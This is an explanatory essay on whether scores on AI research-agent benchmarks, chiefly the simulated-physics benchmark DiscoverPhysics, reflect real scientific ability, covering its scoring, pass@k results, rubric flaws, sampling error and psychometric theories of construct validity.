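# Do gains on a scientific-discovery benchmark carry over to real science? Construct validity in tests of AI research agents

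## What a benchmark score is taken to show

Researchers test AI systems on constructed research problems. In a typical problem, the system runs experiments to find the law that governs an artificial universe. The designer knows the answer, so a computer can score the result. Companies and research groups publish the scores, and many readers take them as signs of how well AI can do science in general. Whether the scores do show this is a question of construct validity, a term from psychological testing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, explains that a test has construct validity if it measures what its designers mean it to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a comparison of 56 benchmarks, reports that few AI benchmarks, if any, have been checked for construct validity.

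Each system under test is built around a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece. Its developer first sets its billions of internal numbers, called weights, by training it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it takes actions, such as running code or an experiment, and sees the results. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) describes one such loop. On each turn, the model receives the record of everything done so far and picks a tool to use. The result is added to the record, and the loop repeats until the model finishes the task or runs out of turns.

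A score therefore measures the whole agent, meaning the model together with its tools, instructions and notes, though people usually credit it to the model alone. Chandra and colleagues left the weights of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 unchanged and gave the model written lessons from earlier attempts. It then solved 83% and 96% of the puzzles on the two hardest levels of a simulated physics set, where the unaided model almost never succeeded.

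A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, used to compare different systems or successive versions of one system. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scorer grades the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make actions that lead to high grades more likely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's models learn in this way to think at length before answering, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. A benchmark's automatic scorer can also grade attempts during training, so any benchmark that has one can be used for both training and testing. This double use causes much of the difficulty in interpreting scores.

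*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents a law-discovery benchmark of this kind. Each task takes place in a simulated world where particles move under a hidden law, which the designer has set and the agent can investigate only through experiments. The law might be a version of gravity that fades unusually fast with distance, or an ordinary-looking force with invisible particles also pulling. In each round the agent chooses where to place test particles, how fast they start, what charge they carry and when to measure them. The simulator returns their positions and velocities, with noise added to imitate measurement error. After a fixed number of rounds the agent must submit a short explanation of the world's physics and a program that predicts how particles will move.

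### Three claims about a score

Suppose an agent does well at this. People draw at least three conclusions from such a result, often without separating them:

- (a) A model with a high score is good at research.
- (b) Scores that rise from one generation of models to the next show that research ability is rising.
- (c) Training that raises the score also raises research ability.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI testing, advises authors to state how a score should be interpreted, and what decision it is meant to inform, before they treat a difference in scores as a difference in ability. This advice matters because a single published number can prompt all three claims.

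*Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1* (Buntz, 2026) reports one such score. Anthropic said that its September 2026 model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a benchmark of scientific research tasks for agents. The previous version, Fable 5, scored 24.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4%. The comparison with Sol suggests that Fable 5.1 is the better researcher (claim (a)), and the comparison with Fable 5 suggests that research ability has gone up a great deal in one generation (claim (b)).

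The size of that second jump calls for some caution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same release also reports the model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks, where a model from June 2024 scores 130. The new model scores about 162 and its predecessor about 159.5, with widely overlapping margins of error, and Anthropic judges the two comparable at AI research and development. This does not contradict the doubled score, since the tasks differ, but a reader who had seen only the doubled score would probably have expected a larger difference between the two models.

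Neither comparison is evidence for or against claim (c), because the scores do not show what changed between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The rise could have come from more general training or from more practice on tasks resembling the benchmark.

An invented example shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. A developer releases four models, one a year, and runs each on a law-discovery benchmark. Each model also attempts the same 20 unsolved problems from working laboratories, and experts judge how many it has solved. The developer later trains the third model further, using reinforcement learning on thousands of simulated worlds built like those in the benchmark.

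| Model (invented figures) | Benchmark score | Laboratory problems solved, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 2 |
| Second | 20% | 4 |
| Third | 35% | 7 |
| Fourth | 50% | 10 |
| Third, after training on simulated worlds | 60% | 7 |

Claims (a) and (b) hold without exception among the four released models. Models with higher scores solve more laboratory problems, and both numbers rise every year. In this story, they rise together because each model has had more general training than the one before, and general training helps with both kinds of work. Each five-point gain on the benchmark goes with one extra laboratory problem solved.

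The specially trained model scores 60%, so that rule predicts it will solve 12 problems, but it solves 7, the same as before. In training it learned habits suited to the benchmark. It opens every session with widely spaced particles at rest, runs through the dozen or so force laws that the designers tend to use, and words its explanations in a way that the grader scores highly. None of this helps in a laboratory where the hard part is deciding what to measure, or noticing that an instrument has drifted. The rise from 35% to 60% is a trained gain, which is a rise in score caused by training on the benchmark or on tasks built to resemble it. The training produced no transfer, which is an effect of training on one kind of task on performance at another. Claim (c) is that trained gains transfer to research.

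If claim (c) fails, the other two soon weaken. Once the specially trained model goes on sale, it is an exception to claim (a), because it has the top score but middling research ability. If every developer then trains in the same way, next year's scores rise while research does not improve, and claim (b) fails too. A benchmark can thus be a good guide to research ability for years and then stop being one because developers began to train on it. Past agreement between scores and research is evidence about models whose developers had not yet trained on the benchmark.

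Other combinations are possible. Practice in simulated worlds might teach every model a useful habit, such as changing one thing at a time, and make each a slightly better researcher. Claim (c) would then be true, even if claim (a) were false because the models' ranking on the benchmark mostly reflected something else, such as how much physics each had memorised. Or benchmark scores and research performance might both rise over the years while, among models released in the same month, the better scorer was no better at research. This would support claim (b), but the benchmark would not help a buyer choose between two current models.

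So each claim needs its own evidence. Evidence for claim (a) comes from comparing models at one time, and evidence for claim (b) from comparing generations of models. Claim (c) is causal, and the natural test is to measure one model's research before and after training it.

### The caution in DiscoverPhysics

Wiemann and colleagues raise the question of whether gains on their own benchmark carry over to real science. They gave each of eleven models five attempts at each of 22 simulated worlds. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed an average of about 26% of the worlds on a single attempt, and passed 50% at least once in five attempts. They take gaps of this kind as a sign that reinforcement learning could meaningfully improve scores, because it strengthens behaviour a model already produces some of the time. A model that solves a world once in five tries gives the training program a successful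 attempt to reward and failed ones to compare it with.

They write that the gap is evidence that training could improve performance on DiscoverPhysics specifically, "not that the resulting capabilities would generalize to scientific ...". Finding out whether they would generalize would take further work. In the terms used above, they expect that training could raise the benchmark score, but they do not assert claim (c).

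Wiemann and colleagues argue that a jump in score after training, which many readers would find impressive, would leave open whether the gain carries over to real science. They trained no models, so they have no failed transfer to report, and they do not predict one. Their expectation that training would raise scores also applies to fewer models than they suggest. They write that all models did substantially better with five attempts than with one, but in their own results four of the eleven passed no world in any attempt. For those four, a reward based only on passing would have given the training program nothing to reinforce, though a reward for partly correct explanations might have.

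### Who relies on the scores

Developers rely on claim (c) when they choose what to train on. Simulated worlds are attractive for this because they need no laboratory and the answer is always available for checking. *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (2026) describes how to turn scientific data analysis into training material. Each task combines a hypothesis and a dataset with a verifier, a program that checks the work. The agent earns reward for progress along the way, because a single reward at the end gives little indication of which steps helped. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) presents simulated worlds designed from the start for both measurement and training. A model was trained by reinforcement learning on two families of simulated laboratory tasks, one about replicating results and one about comparing methods, and then tested on 38 worlds from those families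 that were not used in training.

Testing a model on new worlds guards against its having only learned the answers to old ones, but does not show whether it would do better at research outside the two families. Some work uses a narrower test. The agents in *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) practised on three sets of scientific tasks, covering cause and effect, physics, and fitting equations to data, and the reported scores come from fresh attempts at the same tasks. The paper states that this does not test generalisation to unseen tasks. A developer who wants a model to do better research, not just score higher, has to assume the untested part of claim (c).

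People who forecast when AI will be able to carry out research on its own rely mostly on claim (b). They plot scores against release dates and extend the line. Anthropic makes a similar plot with its combined index, fitting a straight line through its leading models up to early 2026 and checking whether later ones are above it. Combining many benchmarks makes the line less sensitive to training on any one of them, but it helps less if developers begin to train on a whole class of tasks. The line would then steepen, and a forecaster who did not know about the change in training would move the predicted date of automated research earlier without good reason.

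Developers also use scores to judge whether a model has reached a safety threshold, a level of ability at which they have committed to stronger precautions. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is reached if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically and automation is the probable cause. When Anthropic judged that its September model fell short, it gave most weight to its staff's daily experience of working with the model, but it also used scores. One came from CoBench, an internal test in which a model must diagnose real faults that the company's engineers solved in the past. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and the September model scored lower.

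By then, Anthropic had stopped giving much weight to an older group of automated research tasks because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. Yet it did not consider those models close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. This counts against the simplest form of claim (a), because the models scored above the best humans on a set of research tasks without having research ability at that level.

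Low scores were still treated as evidence. In June, Anthropic (2026) had placed a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, below the threshold for automated AI research because it was less capable than the larger Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Inferring lesser ability from a lower score is the reverse of claim (a). It seems safer than inferring greater ability from a higher score, but it would fail for a model whose strengths lay in parts of research that the tests did not cover.

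Threshold decisions can have large consequences. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical capabilities in hacking, and it then tightened security and monitoring around its most capable models, including those used only inside the company. In a similar decision about research ability, a developer could wrongly assume that gains from training on simulated worlds transfer to real science, overestimate the model, and take unnecessary precautions. It could also dismiss gains that do transfer as practice, and release a model under the old precautions even though it has become a much better researcher.

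## How discovering a law in a simulated world is tested

Wiemann and colleagues released the laws and grading instructions for 11 of the 22 worlds in DiscoverPhysics and kept the other 11 private to protect the validity of the test. The public worlds are two-dimensional and contain 2 to 35 particles.

Each world runs on an N-body simulator, a program that repeatedly calculates the force between every pair of particles and moves each particle a small step. The force on particle i from particle j acts along the line between them, and its strength is a function F(r, qᵢ, qⱼ, t) of their distance r, their charges qᵢ and qⱼ, and the time t. A designer creates a new world mainly by choosing F. "Charge" here means any property that determines how a particle takes part in a force, so mass is the charge of gravity. Each particle has a source charge, which sets how strongly it acts on others, and a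 response charge, which sets how strongly others act on it. In everyday gravity, mass serves as both. Separating the two allows a designer to include a probe that responds to a field without disturbing it. A few worlds also have a force that comes from no particle, such as a steady push in one direction.

The opening instructions tell the agent that it is an expert physicist and must deduce the law of a simulated universe, where the physics may differ from our own. It then has up to 16 rounds of experiments. Wiemann and colleagues added random error to the reported particle positions, equal to about 5% of the variation in those positions. Between experiments, the agent can propose a formula and have a fitting program find the constants that best match the data so far. The agent finally submits its law as a short Python function with up to five unknown constants, which the scoring program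 fits to the agent's own data before testing the law.

### Scoring an attempt

Each attempt receives two grades, one of which is for predictive fit. The scoring program uses the submitted law to predict the paths of particles the agent has never seen, then compares them with the true, noise-free paths. It squares the distance between each predicted and true position, averages the squares, and divides by the variance of the true positions. This normalised error is 0 for a perfect law and about 1 for a law that always puts the particles at their average position. An attempt needs an error below 0.1 to pass. Because the distances are squared, a typical miss can be almost a third of the typical spread in positions (0.32 squared is about 0.1), although Wiemann and colleagues describe the threshold as 10% error.

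The other grade is for the explanation. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, compares the agent's text with a rubric that people wrote for that world and gives it 0 to 10 points, which are converted to a score between 0 and 1. An attempt needs at least 0.9. In the *yukawa* world, for example, attraction dies away exponentially beyond a certain distance. Full marks require the exponential fall-off, a rough value for the distance, and the correct roles of the two particles' charges. An answer with the right idea but a wrong detail earns 7 to 9 points, and one that describes attraction without the exponential fall-off earns 4 to 6.

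An attempt passes only if it meets both thresholds. The headline results use a measure known as pass@k, the expected share of worlds that a model passes at least once in k attempts. If c of a model's five attempts at a world passed, the chance that k of them, drawn at random, include a pass is

1 − C(5 − c, k) / C(5, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Pass@k is the average of this over all the worlds. A world that a model passed once in five attempts therefore counts as 0.2 of a world in pass@1, 0.6 in pass@3 and a whole world in pass@5.

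Pass@5 gives full credit if at least one of five attempts succeeds. That helps show what a model can do, but a scientist who ran an agent five times would still have to work out which answer was right, whereas the benchmark's scoring program already has the correct answer.

### Two attempts at one world

The public world *oscillator* contains a fixed particle at the centre and one moving probe. The agent sets the source strength p₁ of the fixed particle, the inertia p₂ of the probe, and the probe's starting position and velocity. The hidden law is an attraction that weakens as 1/r, multiplied by cos(πt/2). The force pulls the probe inward at first, falls to zero at time 1, pushes outward most strongly at time 2, and completes a cycle every 4 time units.

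Wiemann and colleagues describe two runs by Claude Opus 4.7 that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the randomness in a model's output. Both runs began by covering a wide range of positions and times. In the successful run, the model noticed that the probes' velocities rose and fell over time, and in round 2 it asked for measurements over a much longer period. In round 3 it concluded that the force itself depended on time and asked for a fit. The fit supported this conclusion, and the model submitted the law in round 4, with 12 rounds unused.

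In the other run, the model guessed a constant 1/r force from the early part of the motion and chose very short experiments to check it. At time 0.2 the true force is still 95% of its starting value, so data from such a short period look almost identical to data from a constant force. In round 3, a request for a fit failed because of an error. The model ran even shorter experiments in round 4, found nothing to contradict its law, and submitted it in round 5. Each experiment was a reasonable way to measure a 1/r force precisely, but none could have shown that the force changes direction.

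The appendix also includes a graded answer for this world from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its explanation described a central force proportional to 1/r, with strength 0.8 p₁/p₂, that alternates between attraction and repulsion every four time units. The true coefficient is 5/(2π), or about 0.796. The prediction error was zero to four decimal places, and the judge gave the explanation 10 out of 10.

### Results in May 2026

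The table shows the six models with the highest pass rates among those that passed at least one world.

| Model | Mean explanation score | Normalised error | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Worlds passed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 11 of 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 8 of 22 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% | 2 of 22 |
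| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 9.1% | 2 of 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% | 2 of 22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.24 | 1.0 | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1 of 22 |

Opus 4.7's pass@1 corresponds to 29 passes in 110 attempts. All 29 passes came from 11 worlds, and even in those worlds the model passed only about half of its attempts. Both leading models ran at their default reasoning settings, and Wiemann and colleagues expect that more reasoning could raise their scores.

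### Good predictions with poor explanations

Wiemann and colleagues report that better predictive fit does not always come with better explanation, since GPT-5.5 had the lowest error but Opus 4.7 had the highest explanation score. The explanation scores are weak evidence for this, because 0.61 and 0.59 each have a standard error of 0.03. The counts of successful attempts are stronger evidence. On the public worlds, GPT-5.5 met the error threshold in 35 of 55 attempts and Opus 4.7 in 25. When attempts also had to be well explained, across all 22 worlds, Opus 4.7 had slightly more successes.

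One reading is that GPT-5.5 fits data well without finding the right concepts. Another is that some of the rubrics are at fault. In *LLM-IDEA*, Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026) audited the public worlds and found evidence for the second reading. For each claim that a rubric required for top marks, they checked whether any experiment available to the agent could establish it.

In two worlds, *fractional* and *circle*, top marks depend on a distinction that no experiment could detect. The designers built the force in these worlds from a modified version of the Laplacian, the mathematical operator that links a field to its sources. The resulting force is exactly a power law, meaning it is proportional to the distance raised to a fixed power. The rubrics give top marks for naming the modified operator and fewer for describing a power law. In an example from the benchmark's appendix, Qwen3.5 submitted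 an inverse-square law for the *fractional* world that predicted the new paths almost perfectly. According to Shetty and Braga-Neto, the force in that world is inverse-square. The judge gave the explanation 5 out of 10, partly for missing a "slower decay" that the simulated force does not have.

In these two worlds, a model's predictions were accurate on average in 15 cases, and its average explanation score was below 0.9 in all of them. In the worlds where the data could settle every claim, the score was below 0.9 in 5 of 9 such cases. Accurate predictions therefore sometimes come with a poor explanation even when the rubric is sound, but less often than the overall figures suggest.

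Different hidden mechanisms can predict similar results, so *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) scores only predictions for new experiments. A law that fits for the wrong reasons can therefore score as well as the true one. DiscoverPhysics tries to measure structural recovery, which is how much of the law's true form the agent has found. This is closer to what scientists want from a theory, but it works only if the agent's experiments could have revealed that form.

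### Chosen and random experiments

Wiemann and colleagues also tested whether the agents' choice of experiments mattered by running a version in which the computer picked the particles' starting conditions at random. The agents still saw the data and proposed laws. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better with experiments they had chosen themselves, whereas the open-source models did about equally well either way.

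The two leaders also used extra rounds differently. Opus 4.7 improved steadily as its limit rose from 2 rounds to 16. GPT-5.5 was well ahead with 2, 4 or 8 rounds, but after the fourth round its predictions kept improving while its explanations and pass rate did not. Opus 4.7 overtook it on explanation only at 16 rounds, so a limit of 8 would have reversed their ranking on that measure.

Random choice of experiments is a weak baseline in some settings and a fairly strong one in others. Shetty and Braga-Neto compared mathematical rules for choosing the next experiment on 62 systems of equations, and random choice led to a median error more than five times that of the best rule. But on NewtonBench, a set of altered textbook laws, *Explore, Then Commit* (2026) found random measurements competitive with a rule that selects measurements where candidate laws disagree. DiscoverPhysics does not compare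 agents with a near-ideal choice of experiments, so its results show that the leading agents choose better than chance but not how much they could improve.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separated the choice of experiments from the interpretation of data more cleanly. Agents had to find which variables directly affect an outcome in a simulated system. Given data from experiments that varied one candidate and held the others fixed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right variables in 14 of 15 cases. It did so in 9 of 15 when the experiments left the other variables free to change. Across 13 models that planned their own experiments, Liu and colleagues attributed 94.5% of errors to the experiments and the rest to inference.

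In contrast, the DiscoverPhysics analysis attributed few failures mainly to experiments that could not tell rival laws apart: only 9 of the 50 public-world attempts in which the two leading models missed the error threshold. The difference comes partly from how the two teams classify errors. Liu and colleagues attribute an error to the earliest step that went wrong, so an agent that never collects adequate evidence cannot be counted as misreading it. For the DiscoverPhysics analysis, Opus 4.7 picked the one missing ability that could most plausibly have changed the outcome.

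### Hidden structure

In 15 of the 50 failures in that analysis, the model never considered the right kind of law, which was the most common cause of failure. Both models failed every attempt at the worlds *three_species* and *dark_matter*, where something important does not appear directly in the data.

In *three_species*, 30 background particles belong to three unlabelled kinds, two attractive with different strengths and one repulsive. All ten attempts ended with a law that treated the 30 as identical. In two of them, Opus 4.7 had worked out from the data that the particles differed, then discarded the finding as overfitting to noise. In *dark_matter*, ten invisible particles pull on the probes alongside twenty visible ones. No agent proposed invisible sources. Opus 4.7 once measured an acceleration 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could explain, and attributed it to noise and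 chaotic motion.

Some of these results are out of date. The DiscoverPhysics leaderboard grew from 11 models in May 2026 to 13 by October, when Shetty and Braga-Neto used it. By then, the best average explanation score on *three_species* was 0.94, with accurate predictions as well, so a later model had evidently found the hidden kinds. The best average on *dark_matter* was still only 0.56.

Chandra and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, on two public worlds. With written lessons from earlier attempts, its average explanation score rose from 0.52 to 0.85 on *oscillator* and from 0.58 to 0.92 on *circle*. But *circle* is one of the worlds where full marks depend on a distinction that no experiment can make, so better experiments alone are unlikely to explain the 0.92. The model may also have learned from the lessons which description of the force to give.

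### How far 22 worlds can be trusted

These scores need a task-sampling margin of error if they are used to predict how a model would do in other simulated worlds of the same kind, leaving real science aside. This margin shows how much a score would change with a different but equally reasonable set of tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark with 100 tasks, reports it separately from the run-to-run margin, which shows how much a score would change if the model repeated the same tasks.

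Wiemann and colleagues calculate the margins on their pass rates by resampling attempts at the same 22 worlds. Opus 4.7's pass@1 is 26.4%, with a reported margin of 0.3 points. If the worlds were a random sample from a larger population, the 95% margin from sampling worlds would be about 12 to 16 points, depending on how the 29 passes were spread over the 11 worlds with at least one pass.

Under pass@5, each of the 22 worlds counts as passed or not, so at a pass rate of 50% the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 22), or about 0.107. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 21 points, so it runs from 29% to 71%. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take roughly 385 worlds, and more attempts at the same 22 would not reduce it.

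*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that this standard formula is unreliable for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. The error is small for pass rates near 50%, but for the four models that passed none of the 22 worlds, the formula gives a margin of zero, which would mean they were certain to fail any other world too. An exact calculation puts the upper limit on their true pass rate at about 15%.

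Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5 is also uncertain. Both models attempted the same worlds, so they should be compared on the worlds that only one of them passed. Opus 4.7 passed three more worlds than GPT-5.5. In the case most favourable to Opus 4.7, it passed all eight worlds that GPT-5.5 passed, plus three others. Even then, if the models were equally good, all three differences would favour the same model a quarter of the time, so the pass@5 results do not establish which model would pass more new worlds.

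All of these calculations assume a random sample, but Wiemann and colleagues chose their 22 worlds by hand to cover a diverse range of unusual laws, so the worlds don't represent any defined population. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) mentions the option of treating a benchmark's own tasks as the whole population. This removes sampling error over worlds, but the results then can't support claims about worlds outside the 22.

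Generalising from the hand-picked worlds requires a judgement about how they might differ from others. Deliberate variety could make the average steadier than a random sample's, because no single type of law dominates. Similarity between worlds makes the average less steady. *Fractional* and *circle*, for example, use the same family of forces, so a model that fails one will probably fail the other. If the 22 worlds formed 11 pairs with a correlation of 0.5 between the results in each pair, they would carry about as much information as 15 independent worlds, and the margin of error at a 50% pass rate would grow from 21 points to about 26. The designers' taste adds an error that no formula captures, since another team might have favoured worlds with more hidden particles and found much lower pass rates.

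The judge that grades explanations is another source of error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that adding tasks reduces the error from choosing tasks but not the error from the judge. DiscoverPhysics uses a single judge throughout, so if that judge were consistently too strict about wording, testing agents in 1,000 worlds would not correct the error.

### What the agent receives at the start

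A high score would therefore be evidence about other worlds of this kind, with a wide margin. The kind itself is narrow in some respects, because the task supplies the agent with several things before it does any work:

- It has a question. The instructions tell it to find a law of motion and warn that the law may be unfamiliar. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) removes this help by placing models in simulated scenes with altered physics, without a research task or a hint, to see whether they notice anything odd and investigate it.
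- It has a working instrument. Probes start exactly where the agent puts them, and the instructions name the quantities it can vary. NewtonBench and PhysGym, two earlier benchmarks, also tell the agent which quantities it can control.
- The simulator is clean. Its only measurement error is random noise of constant size, which averages out over repeated measurements. No detector drifts or breaks, and nothing outside the experiment interferes.
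- It has good reason to think that a compact law exists. The answer must fit into a short explanation and a function with at most five fitted constants, so an agent whose formula keeps failing can infer that a better one of about the same length is there to find.

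## What construct validity means

The help that DiscoverPhysics gives its agents at the start may be a flaw if people read the score as a measure of scientific discovery, but not if the score only records how well the agents find laws in simulated worlds. Nobody can directly observe the ability to make scientific discoveries. Psychologists have long had the same problem with intelligence and anxiety, and they disagree about what justifies reading a test score as a measure of either.

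### The network around a construct

The classic account is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). It defines a construct as an attribute that a tester postulates and assumes will show in test performance. One of its examples is the "ability to plan experiments".

Some tests can be validated without a construct. An employer who uses a block-moving test to choose workers needs to know only that the scores predict good work. A spelling test can sample the words that pupils had to learn. Construct validity is needed when no single outcome or list of tasks fully defines the attribute being measured. Scientific discovery is such a case, because research results depend partly on luck and equipment, and nobody has a list of all possible discoveries.

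Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct of this kind gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of expected relations among the construct, other constructs and observables. For discovery ability, the network might include the expectation that agents with more of it choose experiments that separate rival laws, reach a correct law in fewer rounds, and do better on unfamiliar data from real instruments. The ability should also correlate with general reasoning, but have little to do with translating poetry. A tester uses the network to predict scores, then checks the predictions. If they hold, the tester can keep treating the score as a measure of the ability, although a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

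A failed prediction is harder to interpret. Suppose the top scorer on a law-discovery benchmark does no better than other agents in a chemistry laboratory. The benchmark may not measure discovery, the network may be wrong because discovery in chemistry and in mechanics are different abilities, or the study may have been flawed, with faulty software between the agents and the instruments. Cronbach and Meehl list these three explanations and point out that anyone who changes the test or the network in response needs fresh data to check the new version.

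They also show how correlations can set upper and lower limits on the share of a score that reflects the construct. The square of a correlation is the proportion of variance that two measures share. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the reliable variance in the creativity scores is irrelevant. If the same test correlates 0.60 with success at laboratory puzzles that call for creativity, at least 36% is probably relevant. The relevant share then lies between 36% and 84%.

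We can't calculate how much of the variance in a benchmark's scores is irrelevant to the construct until we decide what the construct includes. For example, if scores on a law-discovery benchmark had a correlation of 0.5 with scores on a test of remembered physics formulas, at least 25% of the variance in the benchmark scores would be irrelevant, but only if remembered physics plays no part in discovery. That is doubtful, since scientists use what they know.

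### Agreement between unlike tests

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a procedure for checking part of construct validity. Tests that measure the same ability by different methods should agree (convergent evidence), and each should correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant evidence). Every score reflects both the ability and the method of testing, so separating their effects requires measuring at least two abilities, each by at least two methods.

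A classic failure of construct validity is a test of social intelligence that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of other people's mental states. These parts correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, yet each correlated 0.31 to 0.48 with the part of an ordinary mental alertness test that used a similar kind of task. The scores were therefore no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

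A law-discovery benchmark could fail in the same way. For example, 40 agents might take a discovery test and a programming test, each once in a simulator and once with real laboratory data. In the programming tests, the agents already know the law and only have to write code for it. If simulator discovery scores correlate 0.8 with simulator programming scores but only 0.4 with scores for discovery from real data, the benchmark is a better guide to skill with simulators than to skill at discovery.

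### What a test leaves out and lets in

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), describes two ways a test can misrepresent a construct. In construct underrepresentation, the test omits important parts of the construct. DiscoverPhysics, for example, omits choosing a question and building an instrument. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than the construct raises or lowers scores. A musician who already knows the piece will do too well on a sight-reading test, and a poor reader will do too badly on a history test with long questions. An agent could gain marks by recognising a law from its training data, or lose them because a rubric demands a distinction that no experiment can detect, as in the worlds *fractional* and *circle*. Messick thinks both problems affect every test to some extent.

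Whether an influence on scores counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematics, which is arguably irrelevant to mathematical knowledge but part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers' standards describe. Similarly, an agent that writes clearly will probably get a higher explanation grade in DiscoverPhysics, which is a flaw in the test only if making a finding clear to other people isn't part of discovery.

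Messick also counts the social consequences of testing as evidence about validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this combines two incompatible concerns, because support for what a score means is separate from support for what people do with it. The distinction is useful for benchmarks because a score might measure discovery well and still be a bad basis for a release decision if a wrong decision would do serious harm.

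Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, deals with meaning and use by writing them out as steps in one argument, whose assumptions a critic can then check. For DiscoverPhysics the steps would run as follows:

- Scoring goes from what the agent submits to a grade, and assumes that the rubric and the error threshold are sound.
- Generalisation goes from grades on 22 worlds to expected grades on other worlds of the same kind.
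- Extrapolation goes from simulated worlds to scientific research.
- Decision goes from an estimate of research ability to an action, such as tighter security.

A score can be valid for one use but not for another. A developer might be right to use it to choose an agent for more simulated worlds, where the first two steps are enough, but wrong to use it to set safety precautions.

Writing out the argument does not guarantee that it is complete. Messick discusses Kane's earlier analysis of a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Kane examined seven assumptions, but not the one built into any total score, that strength in some algebra skills makes up for weakness in others. The DiscoverPhysics pass rate avoids that assumption because a pass requires both accurate predictions and a good explanation.

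### Borsboom's rival account

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden proposed a much simpler definition in *The concept of validity* (2004). A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid in this sense because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand. Validity is then a fact about the test, whether or not anyone has gathered evidence for it.

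The accounts differ on whether a benchmark can be called valid before anyone has studied it. Suppose agents have an ability to discover laws, and differences in that ability cause the differences in their scores. The benchmark is then valid on the day of its release by Borsboom and colleagues' definition. Cronbach and Meehl would say that nobody has grounds to call it valid yet, because nobody has tested a prediction from the network.

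The opposite disagreement is also possible. Scores on a law-discovery benchmark might correlate with other tests as the network predicts, even though agents have no single discovery ability. They might choose experiments, fit formulas and write explanations using three unrelated processes, which have improved together because newer models get more training of every kind. Cronbach and Meehl would count the correlations as support. On Kane's approach, a buyer could defend using the score to choose a model for work that needs all three skills. But Borsboom and colleagues would have to call the benchmark invalid as a measure of discovery ability, because the ability does not exist.

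This matters in practice once someone trains on the benchmark. If a developer trains one of these agents only to choose better experiments, its score rises while its formulas and explanations stay the same. Anyone who relies on the old correlations will then expect too much of the agent elsewhere. Those correlations show which skills have gone together in the past, whereas claim (c) is about what happens when training changes one of them.

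Cronbach and Meehl addressed coaching with a rule they took from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. Under this rule, a test is a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching raises both test scores and performance at school, and its validity is poor if coaching raises only the test scores. The second half seems too strong, because a test can rank uncoached pupils very well even if coaching would raise their scores without improving their schoolwork.

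### Reliability, realism and difficulty

A test can be valid or invalid whether or not it is reliable, realistic or hard, though people often take these qualities as signs of validity.

Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two measurements of the same trait by methods as similar as possible, while validity requires agreement between methods as different as possible. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study of ten agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. In one set of airline-booking tasks, agents that did nothing passed 38%. An agent that does nothing gets the same score every time, so its score is perfectly reliable but unrelated to skill at booking flights. Caban notes that graders can also agree completely with one another about a record that is itself distorted.

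A single attempt at the *oscillator* world has the opposite problem. It is an unreliable measure, because Claude Opus 4.7 found the law in one run and missed it in another. But the runs differed in whether the model ran an experiment that could show its first guess to be wrong, which is a real part of discovery. More attempts would make this score steadier but would not fix the problem with the airline test.

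A realistic task can measure recall rather than discovery. Suppose an agent receives an astronomer's historical table of planetary distances and orbital periods, with the original measurement errors, and has to find the law that connects them. A model that has read about Kepler's laws in training can give the answer without analysing the table. Messick warns that "authentic" simulations of real tasks need particular care, because a rich setting contains clues that people can use in ways unrelated to the skill being tested. The artificial world of *Oscillator* is much less realistic, but in this respect it is a better test of discovery, because a model that has not seen the solution has to work out the law from experiments.

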